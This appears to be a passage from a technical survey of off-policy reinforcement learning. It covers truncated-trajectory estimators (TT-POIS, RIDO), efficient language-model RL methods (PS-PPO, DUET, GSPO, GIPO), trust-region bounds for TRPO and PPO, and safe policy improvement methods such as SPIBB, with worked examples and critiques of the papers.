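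In the running example with three steps, γ = 0.5, a budget of 300 steps and δ = 0.05, the margin falls from 1.21 with 100 full trajectories to 0.93 with the schedule. This 23% reduction is larger than the 16% for on-policy data because the weights of short trajectories vary less. If the estimate equals its mean, showing that the target policy beats the behaviour policy takes about 1,590 steps with full trajectories and 950 with the schedule.

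TT-POIS is POIS with this schedule and this bound. It computes the schedule once from the budget, the horizon and γ, then collects trajectories of the scheduled lengths in every round. Its penalty is the new margin, with an estimate of d2 for each length. Because the schedule needs no feedback, many computers can collect the trajectories in parallel.

Poiani and colleagues compared TT-POIS with POIS on three control tasks. In dam control, the policy chose how much water to release every three days over three simulated years, to meet a town's demand without flooding. In Reacher, it had to move the tip of a two-jointed robot arm to a target. In the supply-chain task, it ordered goods for a four-stage chain over 30 days of uncertain demand. The budget for each update was 8,640 steps in dam control, 8,000 in Reacher and 3,900 in the supply-chain task.

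TT-POIS did better than POIS on all three tasks at both γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.95, with a larger advantage at 0.95. Each setting had only five runs, but the comparison was otherwise fair to POIS, since Poiani and colleagues tuned the settings for POIS and then reused them for TT-POIS. A smaller penalty allows larger policy changes, much as a larger δ would. If the tuning already gave POIS its best δ, larger changes alone would probably not have helped it, so the better estimates from TT-POIS presumably matter too.

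Some of the gain may come from the weights rather than the schedule. Shorter trajectories reduce the noise that the ratios of later actions add to early rewards, but D-POIS avoids those ratios without changing the trajectories. Comparing TT-POIS with D-POIS would have shown how much the schedule adds, but the experiments compare it only with the original POIS.

The practical version also differs from the theory. Like POIS, it tunes δ and uses the largest observed reward in the penalty. On Reacher, rewards approach zero as the policy improves, which would make the penalty vanish, so Poiani and colleagues set a minimum value for it. They also clipped the importance weights to prevent numerical failures in tasks with discrete actions.

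### Rewards only at the last step or only at the first

The fixed schedule depends on the budget, the horizon and the discount factor, but not on where the rewards occur. If the only reward in the three-step example comes at the last step, the schedule collects 29 samples of it instead of 100, and the variance of the estimate is 3.4 times as large. Full trajectories are the best choice here, since a trajectory that stops earlier provides no information about the return.

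The loss grows with the horizon. With a horizon of 50 steps, γ = 0.9 and a budget of 50,000 steps, only 6 trajectories reach the end under the schedule, compared with 1,000 if all of them run to the horizon, so the variance is about 170 times as large. Poiani and colleagues point out that discounting shrinks a distant final reward to almost nothing, so the error is small in absolute terms with either method. This is true, but the return is equally small, and an analyst comparing two policies needs to know which has the higher return.

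They also defend the schedule by saying that people usually set γ close to 1 when the reward comes late, and that the schedule then approaches full trajectories. The second claim contradicts the formula, because as γ approaches 1, cₜ approaches 2(T − t) − 1, which still falls steadily from the first step to the last. With 100 steps and a budget of 10,000, only 10 trajectories reach the end, compared with 100 if every trajectory runs to full length, so the variance of the estimate of a final reward is ten times as large. For a task such as predicting patient survival, the fixed schedule is a poor choice at any discount factor.

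In one experiment with sparse rewards, an agent had 100 steps to reach the far end of a corridor. It got no reward until it arrived, then a reward of 1 at every remaining step. TT-POIS learned as quickly as POIS over 15 runs, but this task was much easier than one with a single reward at the last step, because a good policy could arrive early and collect rewards for most of the trajectory. When the agent instead got feedback at every step in a longer corridor, TT-POIS learned clearly faster than POIS, especially at lower discount factors.

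If only the first reward matters, the schedule is better than full trajectories but still wastes budget on later rewards. In the three-step example, it collects 187 samples of the first reward, compared with 100 from full trajectories and 298 from the best schedule that includes one full trajectory. With 50 steps and γ = 0.9, the figures in the same order are about 5,100, 1,000 and 49,951.

### Choosing the lengths from the data

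In 2023, Poiani, Nobili and colleagues, in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, proposed an adaptive alternative called RIDO (Robust and Iterative Data collection strategy Optimization). They start from the exact variance of the estimate under a fixed schedule:

variance = Σ fₜ/nₜ, where fₜ = γ²ᵗ · Var(rₜ) + 2 · Σ γᵗ⁺ᵗ′ · Cov(rₜ, rₜ′)

The sum in fₜ runs over all later steps t′. A reward that never varies adds nothing to the variance, so its step needs samples only if later rewards need them. Full trajectories minimise the variance when only the last reward varies, and one-step trajectories minimise it when only the first does.

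The fixed schedule is optimal when a single coin toss decides whether every reward in the trajectory is 1 or every reward is 0. In this extreme case, fₜ is exactly a quarter of cₜ. Most problems are less extreme, but the schedule can still be nearly optimal. In the running example, the rewards at different steps are independent and equally variable. With three steps, γ = 0.5 and data from the target policy, the fixed schedule's variance is about 3% above the lowest possible, compared with 29% for full trajectories.

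Since the variances and covariances are unknown at the start, RIDO estimates them as it goes along:

1. Divide the budget into batches.
2. Spend the first batch on full trajectories, and use them to estimate how much each reward varies and how the rewards vary together.
3. Choose the schedule for the next batch that minimises the estimated variance.
4. Collect the batch, update the estimates and repeat until the budget runs out.

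A reward can look constant in a small batch just because its rare values have not appeared yet. RIDO therefore adds a bonus to each estimated standard deviation and covariance. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant samples, so RIDO treats steps with few samples as more variable than their data suggest and samples them more until the estimates become reliable. Smaller batches let the schedule adapt sooner but require more computation.

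Negative covariances complicate the choice. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a reward of 1 arrives at the first step or the second, and γ = 1. The return is always 1, so full trajectories give an estimate with no error. If the analyst cuts some of them after the first step, the numbers of early and late rewards no longer balance, and the estimate becomes noisy. Here f₀ is −0.25 and f₁ is 0.25. RIDO therefore groups a step that has a negative fₜ with later steps until the sum of their fₜ values is no longer negative, then gives every step in the group the same number of samples.

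Poiani and colleagues prove that if no fₜ is negative and the budget is large enough, the variance from RIDO's schedule is at most five times the lowest possible. No schedule fixed in advance can stay within this factor on every problem. But the bound is a weak guarantee in a problem like the running example, where the fixed schedule is within a few percent of the optimum. If some fₜ are negative, the bound has an extra term, and Poiani and colleagues do not know whether it is due to a weakness in the algorithm or only in the proof.

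The experiments covered four tasks, each with two discount factors.

| Task | Horizon | Discount factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 200 | 0.995, 0.99 | RIDO did best; full trajectories wasted late steps |
| Linear control system with random noise | 100 | 0.99, 0.9 | RIDO did best, ahead of the fixed schedule |
| Navigation to a distant goal | 100 | 0.99, 0.95 | RIDO matched full trajectories; the fixed schedule did poorly |
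| Ant, a four-legged robot | 500 | 0.999, 0.99 | No clear difference at 0.999; RIDO and the fixed schedule did better at 0.99 |

Adapting trajectory lengths works well for the linear control system. Its policy quickly brings the system close to a stable state, after which the rewards hardly vary. The fixed schedule keeps sampling those later steps because it depends only on the discount factor. In the navigation task, the reward comes near the end, and RIDO learned to keep its trajectories long.

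The 2023 version measures the variance of the estimate, averaged over 100 runs of 100 simulations each. The 2024 revision instead measures the mean squared error, which also includes any bias. It gives the number of runs as 1,000 in the text but 100 in the caption of the results figure, so the precision of the averages is uncertain. The revision compares each estimate with a reference value from 1,000 full trajectories. This reference value has some error, but the error affects all three methods similarly and should not change the large differences between them.

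### Bias from an adaptive schedule

The change from variance to mean squared error corrects a mistake. The 2023 abstract describes RIDO as using an "unbiased policy return estimator", and the main text treats variance as the only source of error. In the revised *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, Poiani, Metelli and colleagues (2024) explain that the estimate is unbiased only if the schedule is fixed in advance. When earlier rewards influence how many samples are collected later, the rewards and the sample counts are dependent, so dividing the rewards by the counts introduces a bias.

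For example, suppose a reward is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. An analyst takes two samples, stops if they are equal, and takes eight more if they differ. Most often both samples are 1, and the analyst records an average of 1. When the samples differ, the eight extra samples reduce the weight of the early 0. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages about 0.96 instead of 0.9. Such an overestimate is dangerous for a policy that usually does well but occasionally fails badly. RIDO should have a smaller bias because of its bonuses and because every batch includes at least one full trajectory.

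Poiani and colleagues show that the estimate is nevertheless consistent: it converges to the true value as the budget grows. Their new bound on the mean squared error has two parts. The first is the variance that RIDO is designed to minimise, and the second is the average squared difference between RIDO's estimate and the estimate from a fresh data set collected with the same schedule. RIDO does not control the second part, and the bound does not give its size for a given budget. The confidence interval for fixed schedules does not apply to RIDO.

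An analyst who needs an unbiased estimate can keep the adaptive schedule and take a plain average of the batch estimates. Each batch's schedule depends only on earlier batches, so the estimate from each batch alone is unbiased, and so is their average. The bias comes from pooling all the samples and dividing by the total counts. The plain average may have a higher variance, since it gives a batch with few samples of a reward as much weight as one with many.

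RIDO also has a narrower use than TT-POIS. It evaluates the policy that collects the data, without importance weights, and Poiani and colleagues leave extending it to policy search for future work.

### Shorter updates for language models

Two methods from 2026 apply similar ideas to training language models, where a trajectory is an answer and each token is a step. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) reduces the computation needed to update the model after it has written its answers. Methods such as GRPO give every token in an answer the same credit, based on the final reward, and compute a gradient through the whole answer. PS-PPO chooses a random cut-off for each answer and computes the gradient only for the tokens before it.

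If token t has a probability ξₜ of coming before the cut-off, PS-PPO divides its gradient by ξₜ. A token kept in one answer out of four is therefore given four times the weight, so the average update is the same as with the full answers. This division is the counterpart, for random cut-offs, of dividing each reward by nₜ. The best probabilities are again proportional to a square root, here of an estimate of how much each token affects the variance of the update, before adjustments to stop them rising with t. The estimate is low when the answer so far already makes the final reward predictable.

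A reward that comes only at the end puts the fixed schedule at a disadvantage, but not PS-PPO, because the model still writes every answer in full and gets its reward. Even the tokens in a short prefix therefore get the right credit. The cut-off probabilities depend on the answers, but this does not cause the bias that affects RIDO, because PS-PPO draws the cut-offs after the answers are written and corrects for their exact probabilities.

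Hwang and Kim trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and an average of 128 tokens in each update. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 85.0% of MATH500 problems when trained with PS-PPO and 85.2% when trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses full answers. Each update took 1.77 seconds with PS-PPO and 3.23 seconds with DAPO. PS-PPO was also 33% faster than a method that ignores some tokens but still processes the whole answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, PS-PPO's updates were 3.3 times as fast as DAPO's.

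These times exclude generating the answers, which PS-PPO does not speed up, so the saving in total training time is smaller. Very short prefixes lower accuracy, which fell from 37.9% to 34.0% across six tests when the average prefix length was reduced from 128 tokens to 64. Hwang and Kim attribute this partly to noisier updates, because rarely sampled tokens then need larger corrections.

### Stopping answers early under a token budget

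In *DUET*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify writing answers as the main use of compute in this kind of training. DUET reduces this compute by choosing both how many answers to write for each prompt and when to stop each one, under a single token budget. The best number of answers for a prompt is proportional to σ/√L, where σ measures how much the gradient varies between answers to that prompt and L is their average length. The number therefore doubles if σ doubles and halves if L quadruples.

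DUET ends a trajectory shortly after a final answer appears in a recognisable format, such as a number in a box. If none has appeared by a threshold near the 80th percentile of recent answer lengths, DUET normally abandons the attempt. But with probability 0.05 it lets the model continue, and then gives the result 20 times the normal weight. Dropping all the slow attempts would bias training towards problems that the model already solves quickly.

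This correction makes the average contribution right if the baseline, which the method subtracts from each reward, does not depend on the answers. GRPO's baseline does depend on them, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the version that Hu and colleagues ran. Their prompt weights introduce another distortion, which changes the objective but may well help learning. The weights scale up prompts with fewer answers than average but do not scale down those with more. In a batch that averages 8 answers per prompt, a prompt with 32 answers therefore has about four times the influence of an average one.

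A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DUET reached 61.6% accuracy on MATH-500, and training was 1.62 times as fast as with GRPO, which reached 56.8%. With half the budget, DUET reached 62.1% and was 2.51 times as fast. These are each method's best results from several training checkpoints. Hu and colleagues also ran each of DUET's two parts alone at half the budget. Choosing the number of answers gave 61.7% and stopping early gave 61.3%, while GRPO with the same number of answers reached 56.4%. Either part alone therefore gave most of the improvement in accuracy.

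The results were weaker on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues write that DUET at half the budget stayed within 1% of GRPO on every test, but their table shows 72.8% for DUET and 75.7% for GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method also requires answers that a program can recognise and check, which excludes most open-ended writing.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model also gave shorter answers after training with DUET, with a median of about 330 tokens compared with 511 after GRPO. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the preference for prompts with short answers and to the early stopping. There is no obvious reason why a correction that left the average update unchanged would shorten answers this much, so DUET probably changes what the model learns as well as how much computation training takes. Shorter answers are welcome if accuracy holds up, as it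 did on most of these tests. However, training with DUET gives a model little chance to correct a mistake after its first boxed answer.

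## Trust regions and clipped ratios

TRPO and PPO, the two algorithms that outperformed POIS on some tasks, collect data with the current policy, estimate which actions did better than usual, and make those actions more likely, while limiting how far each update moves the policy. They do not weight whole trajectories. Both build on a 2002 theorem about why a small enough change to the policy should not lower the expected return, although neither follows it closely.

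### Advantages and visited states

The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it once and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy. In the running example with γ = 0.9 and no final step, the behaviour policy has an expected return of 5. Taking A first and then following that policy gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so A has an advantage of 0.5 and B of −0.5.

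The difference in expected return between a new policy π′ and the current policy π is exactly 1/(1 − γ) times an average advantage. This average is over the actions π′ takes in the states π′ visits, but the data contain only the states π visits. The algorithms therefore use a surrogate objective that averages over the states in the data and corrects only for the change in actions, so each logged action needs only its own ratio, π′(a|s)/π(a|s).

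This avoids the exponential growth of trajectory weights and lets the algorithm credit a good action even in a trajectory that ended badly.

However, the surrogate ignores changes in which states the policy visits, as Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Suppose a delivery van earns 0 on the main road. On a mountain road it earns 1 if it drives carefully and −1 if it drives fast. The old policy takes the mountain road on 10% of trips and drives fast on 10% of those, so its expected return is 0.08. A new policy takes the mountain road on 90% of trips and drives fast on 80% of those. The surrogate predicts a return of 0.58, but the true return is −0.54, because the surrogate weights the fast driving as if the van still took the mountain road on only 10% of trips.

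Whole-trajectory weights would give the right answer on average because they multiply the mountain-road results by an extra 0.9/0.1 = 9. But d2 would then be about 52, so 1,000 trips would be only as informative as about 19 on-policy trips.

### The improvement bound

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) bounds the surrogate's error. Its method, conservative policy iteration, mixes the old policy with one that appears better, following the new one with probability α at each step. Until the mixture first takes an action from the new policy, it visits states as the old policy would, so the surrogate can be wrong only when the mixture takes a second such action. The predicted gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible error grows roughly with α², so a small enough α improves the policy whenever the average advantage is positive.

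Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies, using the largest distance between them in any state. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced the largest distance with the average one:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ (average advantage) / (1 − γ) − 2γε · (average distance) / (1 − γ)²

Both averages are over the states that π visits. The distance in a state is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. The constant ε is the largest absolute value of the expected advantage of π′ in any state.

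If π′ picks A with probability 0.5 + x in the running example, the average advantage, the distance and ε all equal x. The bound is then 10x − 180x², while the true gain is 10x. The 180x² penalty is unnecessary here because there is only one state, but the formula subtracts it regardless of the number of states. As a result, the bound proves an improvement only if π′ picks A less than 55.6% of the time.

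| Rule for one update, with exact advantages | New share of A | True gain | Gain the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford's step size | 50.06% | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Maximise the bound above | 52.8% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| TRPO's usual limit, explained below | 57% | 0.70 | None |

With γ = 0.99, maximising the bound would raise the share of A to only about 50.3%, because the penalty contains 1/(1 − γ)².

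Unlike the POIS penalty, which accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the log grows, the penalty here accounts for a change in visited states and would be the same with infinite data. The bound also assumes exact values for the average advantage, the distance and ε. An estimated advantage can be positive by chance, and then even a tiny step in the recommended direction makes the policy worse.

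### Why conservative policy iteration needs so much data

Kakade and Langford allowed for sampling error in their full algorithm. In each round, the algorithm estimates the average advantage of a proposed policy and updates only if the estimate is clearly positive. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update is an improvement. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of trajectories required.

In the running example, this method takes about 1.6 million trajectories to detect an advantage of 0.5 at δ = 0.05. The first update raises the share of A from 50% to about 50.04%. The large number of trajectories is consistent with the method's failure on the grid problem of Thomas and colleagues, where 1,400 were too few. They point out that the original analysis was meant to show how the method scales to larger problems, not to guarantee safety in practice.

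Kakade and Langford's guarantee also requires that the algorithm can restart the process from a chosen distribution of states, so that it learns about states the current policy rarely reaches. The guarantee covers only the average return from those restart states, so the return from the real starting states could fall. Restarting is easy in a simulator, but a hospital cannot return a patient to an earlier condition.

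Large problems add approximation error, because a neural network's advantage estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration and its successor, safe policy iteration, still lacked a version with function approximation that kept the guarantee of improvement at every step.

### What TRPO keeps

TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) maximises the surrogate objective but departs from Schulman and colleagues' theory in three ways. It replaces the theoretical penalty on policy changes with a fixed limit on the size of each change, because the penalty would make the steps very small. It limits the average change over visited states, although their theorem concerns the largest change in any state. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

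TRPO measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of old to new action probabilities. Schulman and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 in their robot experiments. In the running example, this limit lets the share of A rise from 50% to 57%, which is outside the range where the bound proves an improvement.

Achiam and colleagues work out how much a step of this kind could lose. Leaving the policy unchanged gives a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy within the limit has a surrogate gain of at least zero. If the advantages are exact and κ is the KL limit, the expected return can therefore fall by at most

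√(2κ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

With κ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.9 in the running example, where the current return is 5. At γ = 0.99 it is about 99, which exceeds the current return of 50, so it rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues use the same reasoning in an algorithm that also limits a cost, such as damage to a robot. A single update can exceed the cost limit by an amount of the same form.

TRPO has worked much better than these figures suggest. In Schulman and colleagues' tests, it learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty on the KL divergence, instead of a fixed limit, failed to learn hopping or walking gaits that moved forward. The researchers could test a limit on the largest KL divergence only on the simple cart-pole task, where TRPO learned somewhat more slowly than it did with a limit on the average. These results support TRPO as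 a learning algorithm, but they come from simulations, where a robot can fall thousands of times during training without damage.

### PPO's clipping does not limit the policy

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) drops the explicit limit and clips the one-step ratios. For each logged action with ratio ρ and estimated advantage Â, it maximises

min(ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · Â)

where the clip function replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and one above 1.2 with 1.2. Once the ratio of a good action exceeds 1.2, making the action still more likely no longer raises the objective. The same is true of making a bad action less likely once its ratio is below 0.8. If every ratio stayed within this range, the total variation distance could not exceed 0.1.

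But clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratios further outside the clipping range. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2022) explain in *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* that every ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, and a high learning rate can take the ratios far outside the range.

Suppose a bad batch in the running example gives the estimated advantages the wrong signs, and the first step cuts the share of A from 50% to 8%. The ratios are now 0.16 for A and 1.84 for B. Both are outside the clipping range in the direction that increases the unclipped objective, so the gradient of the clipped objective is zero. Further steps on the same batch leave the share of A at 8%, with an expected return of 0.8 instead of 5. The total variation distance is 0.42, over four times the intended limit.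 Queeney and colleagues address this problem by measuring the distance after each update and lowering the learning rate whenever it is too large.

### Reusing data from earlier policies

TRPO and PPO discard each batch after one update because their bound requires data from the current policy. Queeney and colleagues proved a version of the bound that allows data from any mixture of past policies. The advantages must still be those of the current policy, but the states and actions can come from older policies. The penalty depends on the average distance between the new policy and the policies that produced the data.

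Older data therefore require smaller policy updates. If the newest batch has age 1, the one before it age 2, and so on, dividing the usual limit on update size by the average age keeps the penalty no larger than before. For example, PPO might update after every 2,048 environment steps. If another algorithm updates after every 1,024 and weights the last three batches equally, its data have an average age of 2, so it must halve the limit. It makes twice as many updates, so the policy can still move as far in total, and each update uses data from 3,072 environment steps instead of 2,048. With better-chosen weights on the past batches, the effective sample size can be up to 67% larger than PPO's.

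Queeney and colleagues tested modified versions of PPO, TRPO and a third algorithm on 28 simulated control tasks. On each task, they compared the best modified version with the best original. The modified version did better on 19 tasks and slightly worse on 2. No algorithm learned on the other 7. The largest gains came on tasks where rewards were rare. On one such cart-pole task, modifying PPO raised its score from 166 to 339 out of 1,000.

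The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because Queeney and colleagues chose the best of three settings for them and had no equivalent setting to choose for the originals. But a gain on 19 of 21 tasks is probably too consistent for this to explain. The bound accounts for reused data but not for sampling error. The advantages of the current policy also become harder to estimate from old data. To estimate them, Queeney and colleagues clipped each one-step ratio at 1 and multiplied the clipped ratios together.

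### GIPO

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GIPO*, deal with much older data. Many of the ratios are then outside PPO's range before the update even starts, and an action whose advantage would push its ratio further out contributes nothing. GIPO instead multiplies each advantage by

ρ · exp(−(ln ρ)² / (2σ²))

With σ = 1, this multiplier is 1 at a ratio of 1, peaks at 1.65 when the ratio is about 2.7, and falls to 0.71 at a ratio of 10. Extreme ratios have little influence, but their gradients are never exactly zero.

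Because the multiplier cannot exceed exp(σ²/2), Hoeffding's inequality applies. With N independent samples and exact advantages no larger in size than ε, the estimated average is within

ε · exp(σ²/2) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example with σ = 1, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.22 on the scale of the return. For the target policy that picks A 80% of the time, GIPO's surrogate gain is 2.92 and the true gain is 3, so the estimate would be quite informative.

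However, this bound applies only to the surrogate. A separate theorem connects the surrogate to the expected return by subtracting a penalty for visited states and another for the bias from shrinking the ratios. With σ = 1, the bias penalty in the running example is at least 6.1, more than the current return of 5. It is this large even when the new and old policies are identical and the true bias is zero. Raising σ to 3 reduces the bias penalty to about 2.4 but makes the sampling margin 55 times as wide.

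Lu and colleagues do not optimise this lower bound in practice. Like the Cantelli bound in POIS, their sampling bound does not correct for choosing the policy with the same data. GIPO therefore accounts for one source of sampling error but does not provide a usable confidence bound on the return.

The experiments are more encouraging, especially with old data. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, Lu and colleagues slowed data collection until about 88% of the stored samples came from policies at least 10,000 updates old. Over five runs per task, the normalised scores were 0.730 for GIPO with σ = 1, 0.412 for SAPO, another smooth alternative to clipping, and 0.180 for PPO. All six GIPO settings scored higher than both. With fresh data, the differences were smaller and the ranking varied by task. On four classic control tasks, GIPO's best score was 0.81 and PPO's was 0.79.

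PPO is a weak baseline for GIPO when most of the data are stale. Queeney and colleagues had already modified PPO's clipping to centre the permitted range on each action's ratio at the start of the update, so that old samples start inside the range. Lu and colleagues did not compare GIPO with that version.

### Ratios over thousands of tokens

Language-model training uses the same ratios, computed either for single tokens, which correspond to steps, or for whole answers, which correspond to trajectories. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states TRPO's bound for whole answers, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. Nothing follows the action, and the new model gets the same prompts as the old one, so the surrogate is exact and needs no penalty for a change in which states are visited.

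The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the answer is about 21,000. GRPO and its variant DAPO avoid such extreme ratios by giving each token its own ratio, which is 1.01 in this example. But the state is then the text written so far, so the surrogate again leaves out how changes to the probabilities of earlier tokens affect which texts the model reaches.

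GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), introduced in 2025, is a compromise. It takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, clips it once per answer, and applies the result to every token (*HISPO*, 2026). In the example above, the geometric mean is 1.01. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage of training its agents, on the grounds that token ratios vary too much and can make the gradients unstable over long trajectories. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains a search agent, adds that the geometric mean keeps the ratios of short and long answers on a similar scale.

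*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) describes two drawbacks of GSPO. Every token in an answer gets the same ratio, which makes the credit for individual tokens less precise. GSPO also often needs tight clipping limits to remain stable when the policy changes a lot, and these limits can slow learning. A variant called GSPO-token allows each token its own advantage, but it is identical to GSPO if all the tokens in an answer have the same advantage.

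The geometric mean is also no longer an importance weight. If we used it as a weight in the fifty-step running example with γ = 1, the average estimate would be 20.4 for the policy that picks A 80% of the time and 19.8 for one that picks A 20% of the time, while their true expected returns are 40 and 10. This error may do little harm in training, where the ratio only adjusts the size of small updates, but it means GSPO's ratios can't be used to estimate how good a new model is.

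Weighting by the ratio may not matter much for training. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems using a GSPO-style method, with and without the ratios as weights, and kept the clipping rule in both runs. The training reward curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that GSPO works mainly because clipping limits large changes, though the paper calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model and one data set.

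The ratios can also be wrong because developers often use one program to generate answers and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the difference is 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the ratio for a 4,000-token answer is wrong by a factor of about 54, while the geometric mean of the token ratios is wrong by only 0.1%. Using the generating program's probabilities in the denominator removes the error, but the ratio for the whole answer still has high variance.

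*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the trust-region bound as a common basis for these methods. As in TRPO, the bound concerns the largest change in any state. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* instead limits the average KL divergence over prompts. None of these language-model methods gives a probability that the updated model is at least as good as the old one. A developer who wants that assurance needs a separate test, such as the one Chittepu and colleagues run on held-out prompts before releasing a model.

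## Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

HCPI accepts or rejects a whole policy, and TRPO limits the average change over all visited states. But a log usually contains thousands of examples of some decisions and hardly any of others. A hospital may have plenty of data on how to dose mild cases and almost none on an unusual treatment for rare ones. It could change its rule for the mild cases and keep the old rule for the rest.

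Methods that keep the old policy where data are scarce estimate a model of the environment instead of weighting trajectories. They estimate P(s′|s, a) as the fraction of times that taking action a in state s led to s′ in the logged data. This avoids the long product of ratios, but the estimated probabilities may be badly wrong for state-action pairs with few visits.

### The largest worst-case gain

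Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start by working out which models the data allow. With S states, A actions and N(s, a) visits to a pair, the estimated probabilities P̂ satisfy

Σ |P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a)| ≤ √( 2 · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ) / N(s, a) )

for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum runs over all next states s′ and can never exceed 2. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, a pair with 12 visits or fewer therefore has no useful bound at all.

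Petrik and colleagues then choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline, where the worst case is taken over all the allowed models. The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain cannot be negative. If the true environment is among the allowed models, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline. The bounds on the model hold whichever policy is chosen, so this method needs no separate test set.

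It also compares the two policies within the same model, which can change whether a candidate is accepted. Suppose a candidate earns 1 more than the baseline in a well-understood state, and both then act identically in a poorly understood state worth either 10 or −10. The candidate's return is 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. A test that compares the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case would reject the candidate, although it is better by 1 in both models.

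The best choice may be to pick between actions at random. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in one model and 1 in another. An action that earns 3 and 1 improves on the baseline only in the first model, and an action that earns 2 in both improves on it only in the second. Choosing each action half the time gains 0.5 on average in either model.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their practical version assumes the model is exact for the baseline's own actions, which usually have the most data. This makes the problem tractable, but the proof of safety no longer holds. In a simulation of customers using a website, the approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples, whereas planning with the estimated model alone could do much worse.

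### Copying the baseline's probabilities

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use a simpler rule. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts the visits to each state-action pair. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline. Subject to this constraint, SPIBB finds the policy with the highest return in the estimated model. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and is unrelated to bootstrap confidence intervals.

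For example, suppose a machine alternates between day and night shifts, which are the two states, and γ = 0.9 per shift. Running at normal speed earns 1 and running fast earns 2. But running fast at night has a 50% chance of breaking the machine, in which case it earns nothing that night or afterwards. The baseline runs fast on half the days and 1% of the nights. The log covers 200 days and 200 nights, including two fast nights, and by luck the machine didn't break on either.

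| Policy | Fast days | Fast nights | Return in the estimated model | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 1% | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| Planning with the estimated model | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 4.9 |
| SPIBB with a threshold of 10 | 100% | 1% | 15.3 | 14.9 |
| Best possible | 100% | 0% | 15.3 | 15.3 |

Ordinary planning treats fast nights as harmless because the model contains no breakdowns. SPIBB changes the day shift, where there is enough data, but copies the baseline at night. Copying also preserves the baseline's mistakes, here the 1% of nights run fast, which lower the return by about 0.3.

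With more than two actions, SPIBB can change part of the policy within a state. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, the baseline picks four actions with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and their estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first and last actions have too few visits, so SPIBB leaves their probabilities at 10% and 20%. It gives the remaining 70% to the third action, which has a higher estimated value than the second, even though the fourth has the highest.

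A variant lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it. In this example, it drops the first action and gives the third a probability of 80%. The variant has no proof of safety, but it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

### How many visits the guarantee requires

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy satisfies

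J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ

where

ζ = [4 · V_max / (1 − γ)] · √( 2 · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) / N ) − [Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(baseline)]

V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a return, and Ĵ is the expected return in the estimated model. The slack ζ is the largest loss that the guarantee allows. It shrinks as the threshold rises or the predicted gain grows. The guarantee rules out a loss only if ζ is zero or less.

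In the machine example, with the broken machine counted as a third state and δ = 0.05, the slack at a threshold of 10 is about 980. No return can exceed 20, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing the slack to zero would require a threshold of about 1.5 million and a log covering about 3 million days.

The gap is similar in the experiments. Laroche and colleagues got good results with a threshold of 20 in a gridworld with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With that threshold and δ = 0.05, the first term of the slack is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million visits to every pair the algorithm can change. Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to tune, so the evidence that SPIBB is safe in practice comes from simulations rather than the theorem.

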